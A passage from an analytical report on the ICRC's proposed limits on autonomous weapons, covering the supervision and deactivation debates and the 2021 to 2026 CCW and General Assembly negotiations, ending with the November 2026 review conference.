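| Situations of use | "such as" those without civilians | "avoid concentrations of civilians" | "namely" those without civilians |
| Supervision and deactivation | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | The same "to the maximum extent feasible", with a fallback | The same "to the maximum extent feasible", with a fallback |

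The limit on targets became a firm rule in 2024 and stayed one, but the limit on situations of use varied. The 2024 wording was milder than the example given in 2021, because a commander can avoid "concentrations" of civilians and still use a weapon near a few farmhouses. The ICRC took the term from existing rules on bombardment, mines and incendiary weapons, so many governments had already accepted it elsewhere. By late 2025 the ICRC wanted no civilians present at all. But when it asked states in August 2026 to restore the limit on targets to their draft, it did not propose a clause to keep the weapons away from civilians.

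The 2024 text further qualifies the requirement for supervision with the word "feasible". The law on precautions defines this as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an army can argue that supervision was not feasible in a particular operation. If the user cannot intervene, the 2024 text requires a mechanism that automatically destroys or neutralises the weapon. It also requires a back-up that permanently deactivates the weapon, for instance when its battery runs out. A 1907 treaty already required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

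The ICRC's fallback applies only where the user cannot intervene. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", instead calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism. An army could read this as permission to rely on a timer even when it could have enabled an operator to intervene.

### Would the limits rule out most use on land?

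Most of the land that armies fight over has farms, roads and villages. Allowing autonomous weapons to operate only where there are no civilians would therefore confine them on land to places such as fenced bases, deserts and front lines that civilians have left. According to the ICRC, proponents claim as one advantage that these weapons could keep an enemy out of an area without soldiers or constant monitoring, much as a minefield does. To do that, the weapons would have to stay active for long periods with little supervision, which the limits are meant to prevent.

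The ICRC has not estimated how much use on land would remain. It wants strict limits in cities because soldiers and civilians are mixed together there, and because damage to services such as water or power can harm people far from the strike. A user who does not know where a strike will happen can hardly foresee such harm. The limits would leave armies free to use weapons whose targets a person chooses. The 2024 submission suggests that states could exempt a weapon with an autonomous mode whenever its users are not running it in that mode.

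This works well for attacks on vehicles or buildings, but less well for defences against incoming fire. Active protection systems on tanks shoot down approaching rockets, and the ICRC cites them as an example of supervised use. Read literally, the 2025 wording would require a tank crew to switch the system off in any street with civilians. Defences that intercept rockets over a city would have the same problem, unless the limit covers only the airspace in which they strike. The ICRC's example of an air exclusion zone suggests that it does, but this reading would not help the tank crew. An exception for systems that intercept munitions would solve the problem, but the ICRC's proposed wording does not include one.

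The argument from military practice has also become weaker. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said in August 2026 that armies were using autonomous weapons in "broader environments", at greater risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). Armies had probably limited their use partly for practical reasons. The ICRC noted in 2021 that the limits also protected an army's own forces, but that reason will matter less if sensors improve. The more practice changes, the less the ICRC can present its limits as a description of what armies already do. It would have to defend them as protection that civilians need, and it now says that new rules should go beyond existing law where necessary.

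### Machine speed and jamming

Supervision is of little use if the weapon acts faster than its operator can think. The ICRC acknowledged this in 2021, warning that greater speed and scale and more use of artificial intelligence would make it harder for operators to understand what they see and act in time. Defina, the ICRC legal adviser, suggested in Grounded Curiosity that armies may need to design and use these weapons so that they operate at human speed.

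The ICRC takes a firmer position in its legal paper, arguing that an army cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower weapon is feasible and would let a person step in before a civilian dies, the law may require the commander to choose it. The law may also require this if the autonomous weapon would make it impossible to warn civilians. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away has no slower option, so the argument does not rule out ship defences. But a commander who wants to stop trucks on a road often has a slower option, such as a drone whose operator picks each truck.

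Jamming is harder to answer, because armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can carry on after an enemy cuts the link to the operator, unlike remotely controlled drones. But nobody can supervise a weapon once the link is gone. If the enemy in the invented example jams the link for three of the six hours, the operator catches four out of five mistakes in the other three hours and none during the jamming, so the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 1.2 to 3.6. If the weapon stopped attacking whenever it lost contact, the number would be 0.6, but the enemy could then disable it by jamming.

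The ICRC's fallback requires a mechanism that eventually ends the operation, but the weapon does not have to stop when it loses contact. The mechanism prevents strikes long after the weapon's purpose has passed, but it does not protect a bus that drives into the area ten minutes after launch. The ICRC itself says that technical features such as self-deactivation are not enough to satisfy the duty to take precautions. While the link is down, civilians depend entirely on the limits the commander set before launch. An army that expects jamming would therefore need a smaller area and a shorter period than one that can count on keeping its link. The ICRC's call for a "combination" of limits leaves room for such a trade-off, but its proposals do not specify one.

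## How governments, campaigners and critics responded

When the ICRC published its recommendations in May 2021, dozens of governments already wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had been urging a ban since 2018 on weapons that target people without human intervention, calling them "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Early reactions were mostly about how much difference the ICRC's support would make.

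Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* overstated what the campaign had gained. It described the ICRC as asking for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", although the third recommendation would leave ship defences and radar-hunting munitions in service. It was more convincing in arguing that the announcement might prove a turning point, because no arms treaty of recent decades had come about without the ICRC's support and participation.

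Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* focused on how the ICRC had combined two prohibitions with regulation of other autonomous weapons, and pointed to "an emerging consensus on the structure of response". Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, had already proposed similar structures. The French defence ministry's ethics committee had also concluded that some systems were unacceptable and that others needed rules. The ICRC added a legal argument for this structure and for a ban on targeting people, though neither idea was new. It also added the backing of an organisation that governments do not regard as a pressure group.

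Two analysts gave their views within days of the speech in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to take their cues from the ICRC. He saw its position as nuanced, drawing on both advocacy groups and the US government's insistence on existing law. Frank Sauer, of the German armed forces' university in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC had greatly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Scharre also predicted that, if the recommendations gained support, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". Five years later, diplomats were arguing over the word "predictable".

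### Was the ICRC repeating past mistakes?

The most detailed early criticism came from Brian Cox, who taught law at Cornell and had been a legal adviser in the US Army. In *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*, Cox (2021) argued that the ICRC was preparing to bypass the CCW by appealing to the public, as it had over landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns produced treaties that had 164 and 110 parties when he wrote. Cox considered both campaigns failures because neither had outlawed its weapon for all states. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and he thought other states' practice differed too much for either ban to have become customary law.

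Cox preferred the CCW because its members include the governments whose armies do the fighting. These governments want to stay militarily effective, so any limit they all accept is more likely to change what happens on the battlefield. He concluded from the lack of agreement so far that "a ban is currently not warranted".

He was wrong about what the ICRC would do. It had timed its announcement for the CCW's review conference, and in a June 2026 leaflet it was still asking states to use the next review conference to start negotiating a CCW protocol (ICRC 2026). Human Rights Watch, not the ICRC, called for a new process in 2021, while Article 36 wanted states to begin one if the CCW failed to act.

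His argument about landmines is harder to dismiss, though it sets a very demanding test, since a ban can reduce the number of weapons without becoming universal law. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. However, several European countries have recently left the treaty over threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). Cox did not predict their departure, but it fits his view that a ban is fragile when a dangerous neighbour has never accepted it.

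The essay's weakest step is from "no consensus" to "not warranted". Where one government can block a decision, failure to agree shows only that at least one government objects. Cox also appealed to military necessity, which the Pentagon's law of war manual defines as justifying all measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly "that are not prohibited by the law of war". Because that principle takes the existing prohibitions as given, it cannot determine whether governments should add another.

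The essay appeared on Lawfire, a blog at Duke University, with a separate objection in the introduction. The objection was that rules for a specific technology go out of date, and that soldiers would lose respect for the law if it banned weapons that had become better at protecting civilians. The ICRC avoided part of this problem by defining autonomous weapons by what they do rather than by their technology. The rest of the objection depends on whether such weapons would protect civilians better, which remains unanswered.

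### The talks of 2021

The GGE met three times between August and December 2021. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand were among the governments that wanted binding rules combining prohibitions with regulation. France and Germany also proposed two categories, but their prohibited category was much narrower than the ICRC's, covering only lethal weapons that operated entirely outside human control and a chain of command. Few armies would want such a weapon, so they would lose little by giving it up. A drone that hunted soldiers after a commander had activated it would presumably have remained lawful.

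The United States and Russia resisted any treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, both had argued that regulation was "premature". In December 2021 the American delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said its position was unchanged and repeated its reasons. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records that Russia saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions because existing law already applied in full. Russia also expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

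These objections apply more to some of the ICRC's recommendations than to others. A government that already accepts the rule against indiscriminate weapons gives up little by repeating it for autonomous ones, but the ban on targeting people would take away a weapon it might want.

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, extended the experts' work instead of opening negotiations. The experts met for another ten days in 2022, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Their task, which did not commit any state to a treaty, was to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus.

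The limits in the third recommendation made more progress than the bans. In May 2023 the experts agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These limits clearly overlap with the ICRC's list, but the ICRC cannot take all the credit. The Pentagon had required since 2012 that autonomous weapons complete their attacks within a timeframe the commander intended, so at least one of the limits was already American policy.

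### Pressure from the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty increasingly turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In October 2022 Austria read a statement there for 70 states calling for internationally agreed rules and limits. The statement was a sign of broad concern, but the signatories did not commit to either of the bans the ICRC had recommended.

A year later Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, who had succeeded Maurer as ICRC president, made a joint appeal. The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* urged world leaders to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to finish by 2026. Guterres had already proposed that deadline in a policy brief that July. The ICRC had not endorsed a deadline in 2021.

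The General Assembly then passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW experts' text, with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. All three passed by large majorities, but none would have banned anything. A government could vote for a report or a consultation without accepting the ICRC's position, and many probably did.

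Other meetings added to the pressure. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* lists several regional declarations and describes an April 2024 conference in Vienna, attended by 144 states, as the largest on the subject outside the UN. But Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, said in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically be missed. He also warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW's members could not agree, according to the Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin.

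### The experts' text of 2026

In 2023 the CCW states had given the GGE a new task, to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The result could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. In den Bosch revised the working draft after each round of talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how support for the draft grew. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

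The ICRC was among those who wanted to move on to treaty negotiations. In its working paper of August 2026, it called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for them, while listing what had to stay and what was still missing. This was a tactical choice, since the draft lacked one of the two bans the ICRC wanted. The ICRC evidently thought it had a better chance of adding the ban during negotiations than of getting it into a text that every government had to approve first.

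It particularly wanted to keep the definition, and was fairly successful. The United Nations transcript records that In den Bosch read out the agreed understanding of that paragraph hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September. The definition covers a weapon that finds its own targets within a class the attackers have chosen, but not one sent against a specific group they have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. This exemption makes the definition narrower than the ICRC's and resembles American policy, which classed such munitions as semi-autonomous. The definition is also broader in one respect, because it depends on what a weapon can do rather than on the mode in which its owner runs it.

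The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) accepted part of the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Its December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC wanted to keep that prohibition, together with a later requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Those four terms were in the July draft but not the December one, and they were close to the ICRC's own wording of 2024.

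The ban seems to have survived, since on the last day Türkiye still listed the paragraph containing it among those that sounded binding. The ban covers only use, whereas the ICRC would also forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Under an earlier paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, but In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal.

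The United States and Russia forced the removal of the predictability requirement on the final day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. They described about 15 hours of amendments, with roughly ten lawyers each on the American and Russian sides and smaller delegations unable to keep up. Without the requirement, the ban is harder to apply because a reviewer has no agreed list of what to test, and a manufacturer could again argue that a good average error rate was enough.

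The experts left a ban on autonomous weapons that target people out of their drafts. The drafts prohibited attacks on civilians, which are already illegal, but they would not stop a state from building an autonomous weapon to target enemy soldiers. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will recorded that some participants had asked for a ban at a meeting in January 2026. In August, the ICRC proposed a paragraph with the same wording as its 2024 draft.

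It also gave reasons that had played little part in its earlier case. Once such weapons exist, police forces may adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals may also acquire or modify them. These arguments do not depend on how well a weapon can recognise surrender, so they would hold even if Heller were right about that. However, they are predictions about misuse, and governments often keep weapons that criminals also want.

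The experts adopted much of the ICRC's list of limits on the autonomous weapons it would not ban, then loosened it. The December draft said states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also confined the weapons to "military objects", which is vaguer than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature" and could include a bus that soldiers are using. That restriction was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in its own stricter form. The December draft called for a "defined perimeter" but did not require the area to be free of civilians.

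On the last day, the United States and Russia had two more provisions removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and InternetUA. One required a person to review targets that artificial intelligence had selected, and the other concerned ethical considerations. Read literally, the review requirement went further than the third recommendation, which accepts some weapons whose users do not know the specific target. The removal of the word "predictable" probably matters more for the ICRC's proposal as a whole. The final report still contains a general requirement of human judgement and control, and the chair told the September preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people are to exercise it.

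The Pentagon's 2023 directive also relied on human judgement when checking autonomous systems, so the United States was not objecting simply because it thought such safeguards unworkable. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the new version had not appeared by late September. The delegation may have wanted to avoid committing internationally to rules that Washington was about to change, or it may have opposed putting such rules in any international text.

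Governments disagreed at once about the value of what they had adopted. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a treaty. It also denied that "must" in the text reflected customary law binding on everyone. Austria complained that a few delegations had "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agreed that the text fell short of the progress made but was enough to start with.

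### The review conference of November 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, this time naming the CCW's Seventh Review Conference as the clearest path to negotiations. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that they again asked for both bans. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

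*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Magnus Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he describes specifically how the drafts changed. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on a Monday. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed.

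The majority gave way in stages overnight from Friday to Saturday. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and then just "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" the instrument and include "prohibitions and restrictions" in it. Russia reportedly objected to both terms, although the CCW's full title contains almost the same words as the second. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

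The conference ended on 21 November with a decision giving the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The new task goes further than the "possible measures" of 2021 and the "elements of an instrument" of 2023, since the experts are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. But states have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and any one of them can still block its adoption.
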